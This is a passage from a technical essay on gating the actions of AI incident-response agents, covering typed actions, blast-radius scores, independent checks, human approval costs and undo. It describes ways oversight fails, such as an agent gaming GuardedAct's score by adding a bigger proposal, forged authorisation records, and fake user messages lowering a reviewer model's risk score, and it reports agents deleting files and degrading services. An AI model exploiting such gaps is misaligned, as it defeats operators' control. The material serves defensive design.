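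Google's gate, Actus, is the best-described industrial example. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that AI Operator cannot run scripts directly on production and must send its requests to Actus. Google also gives each agent its own identity, separate from any person's, and grants access only when a task needs it. Logs then show which agent acted, and systems can reserve some actions for humans. At AWS, by contrast, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers who used it.

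The agent must not be able to alter the records its permissions depend on. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) tests a gate that hides risky tools from an agent until the recorded state of the task authorises them. The gate reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 100%, when the agent could use every tool, to zero. But when attackers could also forge the authorisation record, 25% of the attacks succeeded.

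### A short list of typed actions

A typed action is a named operation with fixed fields, such as "restart" with a service name and a waiting time. The gate can compare each field with a limit. This is much harder with a free-form command, because one line can delete files, open connections and start other programs.

Bindschaedler proposes seven typed actions: restart, drain, restore traffic, cut off calls to an unstable service, limit the request rate, change the number of copies, and roll back a configuration. Each has a label that determines how the gate recovers if the action fails.

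| Label | How the gate recovers | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Restartable | Repeats the action | Restart |
| Reversible | Applies the exact opposite | Restore traffic, cut off calls, limit requests, change copies |
| Compensatable | Follows recovery steps supplied with the proposal | Drain, roll back configuration |
| Irreversible | Cannot recover, so it blocks the action unless an operator authorises it separately | None of the seven |

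Bindschaedler stresses that these labels do not mean an action is safe, because even a reversible action can do harm before the gate reverses it. In the shop, a cache restart would count as restartable, but repeating it would only empty the cache again.

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses an even shorter list of actions for Kubernetes. Its agent can add one copy of a service, increase the service's processor allocation by a small fixed amount, move one copy to another machine, or restore the previous version of the program. Restoring the previous version is the right repair for the shop's payments leak. The only rollback on Bindschaedler's list is for configuration, so the shop might have to add an action for rolling back releases. He allows this if the operator specifies the new action's label, how to undo it and which resources it locks.

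A short list of available actions will sometimes lack the right repair, as Takayama found when AWS's agent could not restore a firewall rule. The agent should then hand the incident to a human instead of using the closest action on the list. Actus gives agents a list of tools and filters it as circumstances change. It also fills in the details of each request and turns it into a concrete plan that Actus can check.

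### Target, effect and timing

The gate next checks whether the agent may act on the chosen target. Bindschaedler's gate accepts only services in the restart group that his algorithm derives from traces. An operator can also list components that no agent may touch. Addington, a researcher at California State University Long Beach, warns that a security agent could isolate a domain controller, a server that handles logins for a company's network. His proposed gate also enforces maintenance windows and requires more than one party to approve some changes.

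A name alone may not identify the real target. Zabolotnii (2026) tested checks on the files that a coding agent may change in *Trust Is Not a Score*. A simple check that compared each file path as written with the rules, without following links, allowed all 12 changes in which a permitted path led to a forbidden location. The agent that deleted 48,218 live files through linked folders exposed the same weakness. A gate for running services should likewise find out which machine or database a name currently refers to.

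ARBITER also checks a proposed action's target against the evidence. If traces show that one service on the request's path causes most of the delay, ARBITER refuses a language model's proposal to add copies or processor capacity to any other service. A similar rule for restarts would stop the shop's agent, because the trace of a slow checkout request points to payments.

A dry run reports what an action would change without changing anything. Google requires every system that agents use to support dry runs, and Actus always performs one before acting. A dry run can reveal that a command matches 40 copies of a service when the agent meant four. It cannot predict how the service's callers will react unless it includes a model of them.

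Actus then checks that the action targets an open incident. This stops an agent from making changes unrelated to any incident, or from continuing repairs after the incident has closed. The check gives little protection if the agent can open incidents itself, and it does not protect against an incident that began with a false alert.

Actus also looks for other actions in progress. Bindschaedler's conflict keys can lock one service, a group of services or the whole cluster. Just before an action, ARBITER checks that it would not exceed the limit on simultaneous repairs or violate Kubernetes disruption budgets, which set how many copies of a service may be unavailable during planned work.

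A rate limit restricts how often an agent may act, so it can stop a loop before anyone has diagnosed it. Counting actions by target is safer than counting them by agent, since three agents that each restart checkout twice still interrupt it six times. Refused proposals also need a limit. Bindschaedler's gate returns a reason with each refusal and lets the agent try up to three times. This helps the agent correct mistakes, but it also gives a bad proposal several chances to pass. If a check misses 10% of bad proposals and its errors are independent across attempts, at least one of three bad proposals will pass 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

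### Allow, block or escalate

An agent can ask Actus to act without approval (L3). If Actus finds an elevated risk or an unusual state in production, it lowers the request to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not explain how Actus calculates risk or report how many harmful actions it has allowed and how many useful ones it has blocked.

A gate can also make an action less dangerous. GIRA can replace a command with a dry run. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework published without experiments, lists narrowing an action as a possible outcome. For example, if an agent proposes restarting all copies of payments, a gate could limit the restart to one copy.

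Sometimes a check gives no answer, perhaps because the monitoring system is down. Zabolotnii treats a missing answer as a failure, which blocks the action, but notes that this policy can prolong downtime. Operators therefore need a way for engineers to act when a check gives no answer, and they should test it before an outage.

Most of these checks would let the shop's agent restart the session cache. Restarting is on the list, the cache belongs to checkout's restart group, the dry run shows one program restarting, and an incident is open. No other repair is in progress, and this is the first restart of the day. The gate would stop the restart only if it also compared the target with the slow request's trace, or the cache's 10,000 reads per second with the 1,500 that the session database can handle. Google says Actus checks available capacity before it drains traffic. For a cache, the gate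 needs a specific rule about the database behind it.

### How much harm typed actions prevented

Bindschaedler tested GPT-4 agents under three levels of restriction. Some had full command-line access. Others could propose only the seven typed actions, which the gate checked. The most restricted set-up added a verifier, another GPT-4 agent that reviewed each plan. The table shows how often the agents did harm.

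| Set-up | Simulation (100 incidents each) | Test cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted commands | 77% | 90% of 30 incidents |
| Typed actions and gate | 24% | 0% of 30 incidents |
| Typed actions, gate and verifier | 4% | 0% of 50 incidents |

He counted an action as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for more than 30 seconds, compared with the minute before the agent's first action. He ignored the first five seconds after that action. Restarted programs typically recovered in about 30 seconds, so the interruption from an ordinary restart could end just before it counted as harm. The agents needed about 13 seconds to reason, so the comparison minute could include time both before and after the fault began. An action that merely failed to help might then have counted as harmful.

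The drop from 90% to 0% is too large to be chance, but with no harm in only 30 incidents, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 12%. The test application had ten services and received about 30 requests per second, so it may not reproduce the overloads that occur in large systems. Bindschaedler tested a second application with eight services and found no harm in ten incidents, so the true rate there could be as high as 31%.

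The simulated figures are better for comparing the set-ups than for predicting harm. The simulation spread each action's effects through a call graph and made pessimistic assumptions about services with many connections. Bindschaedler says this is why its harm rates are higher than those on the cluster, but they are higher only for the restricted agents. The unrestricted agents did more harm on the cluster. He also acknowledges that his model of harm still needs to be compared with production incidents. The verifier's benefit appears only in the simulation, because typed actions and the gate had already reduced observed harm on the cluster to zero.

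The gate took only about a tenth of a second. Most of the delay came from the agents' 13 seconds of reasoning. Kubernetes could restart an internal service by itself in about 10 seconds, while the agents took about 23. Using an agent for faults that an automatic restart already fixes therefore saves no time.

Newer models may do less harm than GPT-4 when they have unrestricted access, which would make typed actions less valuable. The closest published test with 2026 models appears to be ARBITER's, in which Habibi and Leon-Garcia gave recorded incidents to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7. The gate allowed 77 of the models' 78 proposals and refused one that asked for three extra copies when the limit was one. It also stopped all 11 deliberately invalid or dangerous inputs. The 77 allowed proposals show that the models could follow the format and stay within the limits. But Habibi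 and Leon-Garcia did not test unrestricted agents or measure how often allowed actions did harm, so it is still unknown whether Bindschaedler's result holds for newer models.

### Simulating a repair first

Some gates try to predict how services will react to a repair. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose one such gate, GuardedAct, in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* A language model suggests repairs from a list of five typed actions. GuardedAct then builds a simplified copy of the system, with small programs standing in for the real services. It replays five minutes of recent measurements, applies each repair and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds.

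The simulation calculates a blast radius, B, for each repair. For every service within three steps of the target in the dependency graph, it multiplies the service's traffic weight by the share of the simulated time for which the service is degraded, then adds up the results. A busy service with a weight of 1 that is degraded throughout adds 1 to B, while one with half as much traffic that is degraded for half the time adds 0.25.

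In 500 trials with five kinds of fault, a model comparable to GPT-4 that executed its repairs directly degraded 25.6% of the services that the original fault had not affected. Typed actions without simulation reduced this to 14.2%, and the complete system reduced it to 5.2%. Typed actions therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement. The recovery rate rose from 64% to 78% to 87.4% across the same three setups.

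GuardedAct sent 35% of actions to a human. If each trial involved one action, automatic repairs could account for at most 65 percentage points of the 87.4% recovery rate, and the other recoveries came after human review. Yet the average recovery took only about nine seconds longer than with typed actions alone, and the simulation took eight of those seconds. An engineer could hardly read a proposal in the remaining second, so the trials probably did not include realistic waiting times.

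Another pair of results is hard to reconcile. With a lower approval threshold, only 5% of actions went to humans and recovery rose to 94%. But removing the gate entirely reduced recovery by 14 to 20 points, far more than the 5% of actions still sent to humans could explain.

GuardedAct decides whether to run a repair by calculating its rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B ÷ B_max) × (1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed in the same incident, and r is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily operators can undo a given type of repair. A restart has an r of 0.10, and a configuration rollback has an r of 0.90. GuardedAct runs the repair automatically if RC is at least 0.6.

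If the agent proposes only a restart with B = 2, B_max is also 2, so RC = 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.10, and the restart goes to a human. If the agent adds a second proposal with B = 5, the restart's score becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, and GuardedAct runs it automatically. The restart is just as dangerous as before, but its score rises because the second proposal has a larger blast radius. An agent can therefore get any restart approved automatically by also proposing an action with at least 2.25 times its blast radius.

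The operator can prevent this by fixing B_max in advance. If B_max is always 5, the restart scores 0.64 whatever else the agent proposes. The operator can then decide whether B = 2 is acceptable and adjust the threshold if it is not.

The formula also depends on which way the dependency graph points. Cai and colleagues count the services reachable from the target but do not specify the direction. If the graph runs from callers to callees, no services are reachable from the shop's session cache, because it calls none. Its blast radius would then be 0, and it would get a perfect score of 1 when compared with any proposal that has a larger blast radius. An operator can test for this error by simulating the restart of a component that many services call.

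### One score or several limits

Even with a fixed scale, a combined score lets a good result on one measure offset a bad result on another. In GuardedAct, a configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90, no matter how many services it would disrupt.

Zabolotnii describes the same weakness in a software vendor's introductory example. The example adds three probabilities, weighted 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and blocks a message if the total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be an attempt to obtain credentials scores only 0.38 and gets through. In Zabolotnii's test of coding agents, this rule allowed 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked, while a rule that blocked a change after any single alarm allowed none of them.

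He also proves that if each detector outputs only yes or no, a weighted total makes the same decisions as the stricter rule only when its threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any single alarm is then enough to block the action.

Dai and colleagues use a gate that sets separate limits on a repair's blast radius, difficulty of reversal and uncertainty of outcome, and rejects the repair if it exceeds any of them. On a test application with 41 services, 21.4% of an unchecked language model's decisions led to repairs that failed or made matters worse, compared with 18.3% for fixed procedures and 11.2% with the separate limits. The system with separate limits sent 36.5% of decisions to humans. A version with a single risk score sent only 15.2% to humans, and 15.2% of its decisions led to failed or harmful repairs. Sending more decisions to humans may explain part of the difference between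 the two versions, but probably not all of it, because another method sent 49.5% to humans and still had a rate of 13.8%.

Separate limits still depend on good estimates for the specific system. Dai and colleagues give cache clearing as an example of a low-risk action, with a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98, but both figures would be badly wrong for the shop's session cache.

### How independent the checks are

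As with alert signals, a second check helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad actions. Both will miss the same action 1% of the time if their errors are unrelated (0.10 × 0.10), 5% if the second misses half of what the first missed, and 10% if they always make the same errors, in which case the second check adds nothing. How often both miss the same action depends on the data and assumptions they share.

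| Check | What it may share with the agent | What it can miss along with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on actions and rates | Almost nothing | A permitted action on the wrong service |
| Rules about the system's state | Measurements and dependency graph | A caller that is missing from the graph |
| Second language model | Model, logs and the agent's explanation | A plausible but wrong diagnosis |
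| Simulator | Measurements, dependency graph and chosen target | A useless repair that looks harmless |

Fixed rules do not share the agent's reasoning, but they may rely on the same data or even on the agent's own judgment. For example, ARBITER's gate can require human approval when the planner's stated confidence is low, so an overconfident planner can act with less human review. In ARBITER's experiments, every action needed approval, so this rule alone never determined whether approval was required.

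Rules also miss whatever their designers did not think of. After Zabolotnii improved his gate using his own test cases, the strict rule stopped every bad change among them and wrongly blocked 2 of 87 harmless ones. He then had a model from another company write new cases without seeing the gate, and the rule allowed 35 of 79 bad changes. After he corrected for test errors and for cases the detectors were never meant to cover, the rule had still missed 16 of 62, or 26%. His best weighted score allowed the same 35 changes because it used the same detectors, so running both rules would have added no protection.

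A second language model can notice problems that no rule covers, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) requires two reviewing agents to approve each security repair, but both run on the same model as the agent that proposes the repair. The paper does not measure how often the reviewers err together. In another of Zabolotnii's tests, two sessions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol agreed on all 72 actions they judged. He warns that this agreement does not make them independent, since they shared a policy and a model family.

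A reviewing model that differs from the agent's model can still be misled if it reads the same text. Zabolotnii cites a deployment in which a language model scored each action for risk, and any score of 3 or more out of 10 required a human decision. When testers added a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs, the score fell below 3. A reviewing model should therefore receive measurements directly from their source and judge them before it sees the agent's explanation.

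Reviewing models can also block too many legitimate actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested small models as gates for an agent doing office tasks. With no attack present, one gate blocked 3% of the actions and left the agent's success rate at 26.4%. An even smaller model blocked 85% and reduced the success rate to 16.3%. In incident response, a wrongly blocked repair could prolong an outage.

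A simulator calculates how a repair affects other services, which the agent may not do. But GuardedAct's simulator assumes that the dependency graph is complete. If the agent uses the same graph, both will miss any callers the graph omits. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct can automatically run a repair on the wrong service if the repair looks safe in the simulation. The simulation's accuracy also depends on what the stand-in programs reproduce. If the stand-in for the session database slows down only when the recorded measurements show a slowdown, the simulation will not show the overload that follows an emptied cache.

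The shop could combine checks that fail for different reasons. A fixed rule could forbid restarting the whole session cache at once. A capacity check could use the database's own count of reads, and a separate model could look for evidence against the diagnosis. Each could stop the restart even if the agent's explanation were convincing.

An operator can measure how much two checks' misses overlap by running known bad actions through each check separately. People who have not seen the rules should write the test cases. If each check misses 20 of 200 bad actions and their errors are unrelated, about two actions would get past both. If ten get past both, the pair has a miss rate of 5%, and the operator should look for what those ten have in common before adding a third check.

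## When to ask a human and what the approval is worth

An action gate can send a repair to an engineer when its own checks cannot determine whether the repair is safe. The outage continues while the engineer reads the request, so the delay is worthwhile only if engineers catch enough bad repairs. In published tests, reviewers missed many bad repairs.

### The case for autonomy and the case for approval

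People who want agents to act alone point to the number of failures. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *STRATUS* that failures are normal in large clouds, where one cluster can have hundreds of machine failures and thousands of disk failures. They argue that practices that depend on human decisions can hardly keep up, and that a repair planned by a human can fail too.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the pace of change to increase as well. Google is planning for AI coding tools to make development up to four times as fast, and they argue that operating costs can stay level only if agents make changes to production systems themselves. Agents would handle routine incidents, such as a local shortage of capacity, and engineers would focus on unfamiliar ones.

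The argument for requiring human approval is that an agent's errors, though rare, can do serious damage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's mistake can spread further and faster than a human operator's. Chen and colleagues call the risk of "making things worse" a main barrier to using autonomous agents in critical systems. Their agent undoes repairs that fail, but this does not help when an action is irreversible.

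Engineers may also know things that no measurement shows. In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, the chief executive of iLert, which sells an incident-response agent, gives the example of a service that reaches its limits when scheduled jobs run at midnight, and sometimes crashes. An engineer who knows this would not look for a faulty release. iLert's agent can store such facts in its notes, but it cannot use a fact that is neither recorded nor evident from the data. Yildiz says iLert currently always keeps a human in the loop.

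### The cost of waiting and the cost of error

Suppose an outage costs a company 1,000 a minute and approval takes 10 minutes, so waiting costs 10,000. If 10% of the agent's proposals are wrong and a wrong repair costs 200,000, an unreviewed proposal causes an average loss of 20,000. Asking for approval therefore breaks even when the reviewer catches half of the wrong proposals. A reviewer who catches 60% saves an average of 12,000 per proposal, which is 2,000 more than the wait costs. One who catches 30% saves only 6,000, so the company loses 4,000 per proposal by asking.

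Reviewers also reject good proposals. If a wrongly rejected repair prolongs the outage by 30 minutes, it costs 30,000. Since 90% of proposals are good, a reviewer who rejects 5% of them adds an average cost of 0.9 × 0.05 × 30,000 = 1,350 per proposal. That reduces the better reviewer's benefit from 2,000 to 650. If the reviewer rejects more than about 7% of good proposals, approval no longer pays. In general, approval is worthwhile when:

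p × c × H > T × K + (1 − p) × r × D

Here p is the share of proposals that are wrong, c is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches, and H is the harm from a wrong repair. T is the wait in minutes, K is the cost of the outage per minute, r is the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects, and D is the cost of each such rejection.

The wait is often the easiest of these to change. Yildiz says that iLert's more mature customers acknowledge an incident within two minutes, and that an engineer woken at 3 AM needs about two more to reach a laptop. iLert therefore aims to finish each diagnosis within four minutes, although some take ten. If the shop calls its engineer when the agent starts to investigate, the engineer arrives at about the same time as the proposal. Two minutes of reading then cost 2,000, and even the reviewer who catches 30% is worth asking, provided the reviewer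 rejects few good proposals.

However, the shop may wake an engineer for an alert that needs no action. If only 15% of alerts are true, as in the earlier example, most calls would be needless, and tired engineers review badly. Calling the engineer only after a second signal confirms the alert would avoid most of the needless calls.

### How much time an agent saves

The delay from waiting for approval matters less if the agent would not have been fast. In 15 test incidents, Bindschaedler compared his agents with the automatic restarts built into Kubernetes. For entry-point services, which receive requests from outside, recovery took 73.4 seconds with the agents and 75.1 seconds without them. For internal services, the agents were slower, taking about 23 seconds compared with 10.

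In the entry-point tests, the restarted programs needed about 60 of those seconds to recover. A gain of 1.7 seconds in so few tests may well be due to chance. Bindschaedler did not try to speed up the agents' reasoning, so a newer system could be faster, but no model can shorten the time a program takes to start. He concludes that the main benefit of his design is safety rather than speed.

These tests had no human approval step. Waiting 10 minutes for approval of a 73-second repair would make the outage about nine times as long. A fault that a plain restart fixes therefore usually doesn't need an agent or an engineer.

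An agent can save much more time when the diagnosis is hard. Yildiz estimates that engineers usually need 10 to 45 minutes to find a cause by hand. The estimate is based on conversations with customers, not measurement, and iLert has a product to sell. If it is roughly right, an agent that finds the cause in four minutes and waits two for approval still starts the repair sooner than an engineer working alone. Google also cut repair time by 10% with a system in which humans made every decision. Companies can therefore get much of the speed they want from agents without removing approval.

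### How often reviewers catch a bad request

Automation bias and approval fatigue make reviewers less reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, and it can affect even the first request of the day. Approval fatigue builds up with the number of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

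Most of the recent measurements come from coding agents. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they object when a request gives them something to judge, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

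Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

The share of bad requests that reviewers catch is more informative than the approval rate. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

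Anthropic had an interest in these results because they supported its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers were also working in an unfamiliar environment where a mistake would not affect them, whereas an on-call engineer knows the system and has to deal with the outage. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% would save the shop only 2,720 per proposal. At that rate, a 10-minute wait would be worthwhile only if a wrong repair cost more than about 735,000.

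The testers would have added little to the automatic check. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of them. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, accepts that an automatic check is better than constant requests for confirmation, but stresses that it still lets 11% of dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

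Reviewers with more time and a professional interest in the result also seem to become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public projects, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews.

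Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation for the rise in approvals, though they don't claim to have proved it. The agents may instead have improved, which would make more approvals reasonable, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. But the changes stayed about the same size, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

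### Risk tiers

If reviewers' attention declines with each request, a company should ask them about fewer repairs. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a simulation that assumed reviewers tire. In it, asking about every action let more dangerous actions through than asking about 64% to 72% of actions.

Risk tiers decide in advance which actions need a human. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how easily someone can reverse them and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. The gate applies its prohibitions first, then allows actions on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a human. An action that nobody thought to classify therefore goes to a human by default. The shop might use these tiers:

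| Decision | Example | Reversal | Damage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Restart the whole session cache | Cannot restore the contents | Three services and the session database |
| Allow | Add one copy of the catalogue service | Remove the copy | Some wasted capacity |
| Ask | Roll back the payments release | Install the release again | Failed payments, or the loss of a security patch |

The cost calculation can help place an action in a tier. If adding a needless copy of the catalogue service wastes 50, even a perfect reviewer would save too little to justify a 10-minute wait. If a mistaken database failover costs 5 million and 10% of proposed failovers are wrong, even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the mistakes saves an average of 68,000 per proposal. Bindschaedler treats actions with effects outside the system, such as payments and messages to users, as irreversible, so an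 operator must approve them however small they look.

The best time for a human decision may be before the incident. Yildiz expects customers to approve whole classes of action in advance and the software to check that the agent stays within them. An engineer can then study a class of repair when a delay does no harm. But production may look different when the agent uses the permission.

At Google, Actus automatically downgrades from L3 to L2 when a request is risky, which sends the request to an engineer. Google assesses the risk based on the time of day, other active incidents, releases in progress and the remaining error budget, which is the amount of failure that the SLO still permits.

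Automatic downgrades tend to arrive together, because a large outage makes many repairs look risky at once. If 20 requests reach one engineer and each takes two minutes to read, the last decision comes after 40 minutes. If the outage costs 1,000 a minute, it costs 40,000 over that time. The engineer is probably already working on the outage as well. The shop could rank requests by how much harm each repair would do if it were wrong, group identical repairs into one decision, and call a second engineer when the queue exceeds a set length.

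An unanswered approval request should expire and go to another person, because treating silence as consent would remove the check when staff are busiest.

### What an approval request must show

A reviewer can judge an action only from the information in the approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command rather than its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

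In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of a request matters. They gave 80 volunteers requests from an agent doing office work. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set, and some of these violations were visible only in combination with earlier steps. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with data the user said not to share. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

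| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, restriction and log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the extra information. The last two groups had the same facts, and the difference in how often they approved bad requests could be due to chance. Each group had only 20 volunteers, so the percentages are rough. Half of the requests were bad, so the volunteers may have been more alert than an engineer who sees a bad proposal once a month.

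If the rates held in the shop, reviewers given the short description would catch 45% of wrong repairs and reject 8.3% of good ones, a loss of 3,250 per proposal after a 10-minute wait. Reviewers whose request stated the consequence would catch 75.8% of wrong repairs and reject 14.2% of good ones, a gain of about 1,300. The 17 extra seconds of reading hardly affect the result, because they cost less than 300.

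Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the original restriction, showing the exact action, stating its combined effect, and linking each claim to evidence. Google requires its agents to record the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for the action and their confidence. The request can also include the result of the dry run. A request to restart the session cache could look like this:

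| Item | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Restart the only copy of the session cache |
| Limit that applies | Session database can handle 1,500 reads per second |
| Consequence | Database receives 10,000 reads per second; checkout, catalogue and accounts may fail |
| Evidence for | Checkout is slow and reads from the cache |
| Evidence against | Catalogue and accounts are normal; a slow request spent most of its time in payments |
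| Unknown | Monthly jobs that the dependency graph may have missed |
| Undo | Nobody can restore the cache's contents |
| If we wait | Checkout stays slow; the other services keep working |

An engineer could reject this request in seconds, but would be more likely to approve "Restart session cache to fix slow checkout?" The request should also include earlier repairs in the same incident, because restarting one copy of payments looks routine unless the engineer knows that the agent has already drained another.

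The source of these statements matters as much as their content. Hossain and colleagues take the action and its history from a separate recorder, not from the agent's account. In the shop, the gate could calculate the consequence from the dependency graph and current traffic, and label the diagnosis as the agent's opinion. The approval should apply only to the exact action shown, so changing the target requires a new request.

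A clear summary can mislead if it is wrong, and Hossain and colleagues did not test whether reviewers would notice an incorrect one. They cite a study in which an interface helped users find agents' errors faster but also increased the users' false confidence. Links to the underlying measurements help only if the engineer has the time and skill to read them.

### Keeping engineers able to take over

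In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skill people need when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to a human operator. Because the machine does the routine work, the operator gets little practice but must still take over in the most difficult situations. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but an on-call engineer can end up in the same position. An engineer who has approved 200 of an agent's repairs may never have traced a slow request by hand, and may be unable to tell that the agent's next diagnosis is wrong.

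Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They write that preserving manual intervention skills that do not scale is "counterproductive", and that engineers should instead design the agents' limits, prepare verified examples for testing, and govern how agents behave. They make a similar argument about code review, expecting a growing volume of AI-written code to turn line-by-line review into rubber-stamping.

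Their argument is persuasive for routine tasks. An engineer gains little by typing the same drain command every week, and designing good limits can prevent more harm than approving repairs one at a time. The argument is weaker for diagnosis, because AI Operator hands engineers the incidents whose cause it can't find. Designing a limit for cache restarts also requires knowing how caches fail. The white paper does not measure how well Google's engineers diagnose faults after working with the agent, so it does not answer Bainbridge's objection.

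Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The shop could have its engineers diagnose some minor incidents before they see the agent's answer, and repair deliberately broken test systems with the agent switched off. They need more of this practice as the agent becomes more reliable, because real incidents give them less.

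The same drills can measure the catch rate used in the cost calculation. The shop could mix wrong proposals into a practice session, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many the engineers reject. It would need a fair number of wrong proposals to get a useful estimate. If engineers caught 6 out of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which is too wide a range to show whether a 10-minute wait is worthwhile. With 30 out of 50, the range narrows to about 45% to 74%. Wrong proposals should be a small share of the total, since engineers who expect half of them to be wrong will read more carefully than they do on an ordinary night.

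## Watching an action after it starts and undoing it

A repair can pass the gate and an engineer's review and still fail or do harm. Once it has started, an operator can only watch its effects, stop it, and try to undo what it changed. Undoing is the least dependable of these because many repairs, including an ordinary restart, change something that no command can restore.

### What to measure

When an agent tells Kubernetes to restart a service, a "success" reply means only that Kubernetes accepted the command. The service may start and then fail almost every request it receives. Chen and colleagues describe this happening in a test of STRATUS, the research system whose repair agent can undo its own actions. One service was using the wrong program file, but all its copies were running, so it passed a status check. STRATUS then sent 117 test requests in ten seconds, and 115 failed. It investigated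 further and replaced the file, and then all 120 new test requests succeeded.

STRATUS stops only when the original alert has cleared, test requests succeed and the system's components are running. None of these is enough alone. An alert can clear because a service has stopped reporting measurements, and components can run without doing useful work.

These checks can still miss harm to other services. After a restart of the session cache, for example, checks on checkout alone would miss the overloaded session database. The monitor should therefore measure every service in the estimated blast radius, before and after the action.

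Queues show whether a service that is running again can catch up:

time to clear = requests waiting ÷ (requests completed per second − requests arriving per second)

If 6,000 requests are waiting at the payments service, and it completes 50 per second while 40 new ones arrive, the queue clears in 10 minutes. If retries raise arrivals to 50 per second, the queue never clears, even though the service is working at full speed.

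### How long to watch

In published tests, monitoring lasts a minute or less. Cai and colleagues, who built the GuardedAct gate, count a service as healthy after it passes three consecutive ten-second checks. In each check, the error rate must be below 1% and the 99th-percentile response time must be within 20% of its pre-incident level. Dai and colleagues count an incident as resolved if measurements recover within 60 seconds.

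GuardedAct uses the service's state before the incident as its baseline, which shows whether the service has recovered. Bindschaedler uses the minute before the agent acted, which shows whether the agent made matters worse. A monitor needs both comparisons, because a repair that has no effect would pass Bindschaedler's check even though the service is still unhealthy.

Thirty seconds may be too short when traffic is low. If n requests in a row succeed, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence). Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 successful requests in a row. That takes 30 seconds at ten requests per second, but ten minutes at one request every two seconds. STRATUS's 120 successful requests rule out only error rates above about 2.5%.

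Slow faults need a different measurement, such as the trend in memory use. If the payments leak takes six hours to fill the memory, a restarted copy will pass every health check for most of that time. But the leak will have used 5% to 6% of the memory after 20 minutes, so a monitor that tracks the trend can detect it by then.

Some harm appears long after the action, for instance when a month-end job fails because it needs the release that the agent rolled back. Operators can't keep an incident open that long, but they can keep the information needed to reverse the change. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEx* for letting people check an agent's results instead of its plans, because results are often easier to judge. They also warn that when feedback comes late, other changes may already depend on the mistake.

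### STRATUS's guarantee

Chen and colleagues tried to make undo reliable enough for an agent to experiment on a live system. STRATUS gives the system a severity score:

severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The operator chooses the weights, which must be positive. A complete outage has infinite severity. STRATUS then treats each repair as a transaction:

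1. **Checkpoint:** it records the state of the system.
2. **Execute:** it runs the repair, which may contain up to 20 commands.
3. **Commit or undo:** it keeps the result if severity is no higher than at the checkpoint. Otherwise, it restores the recorded state.

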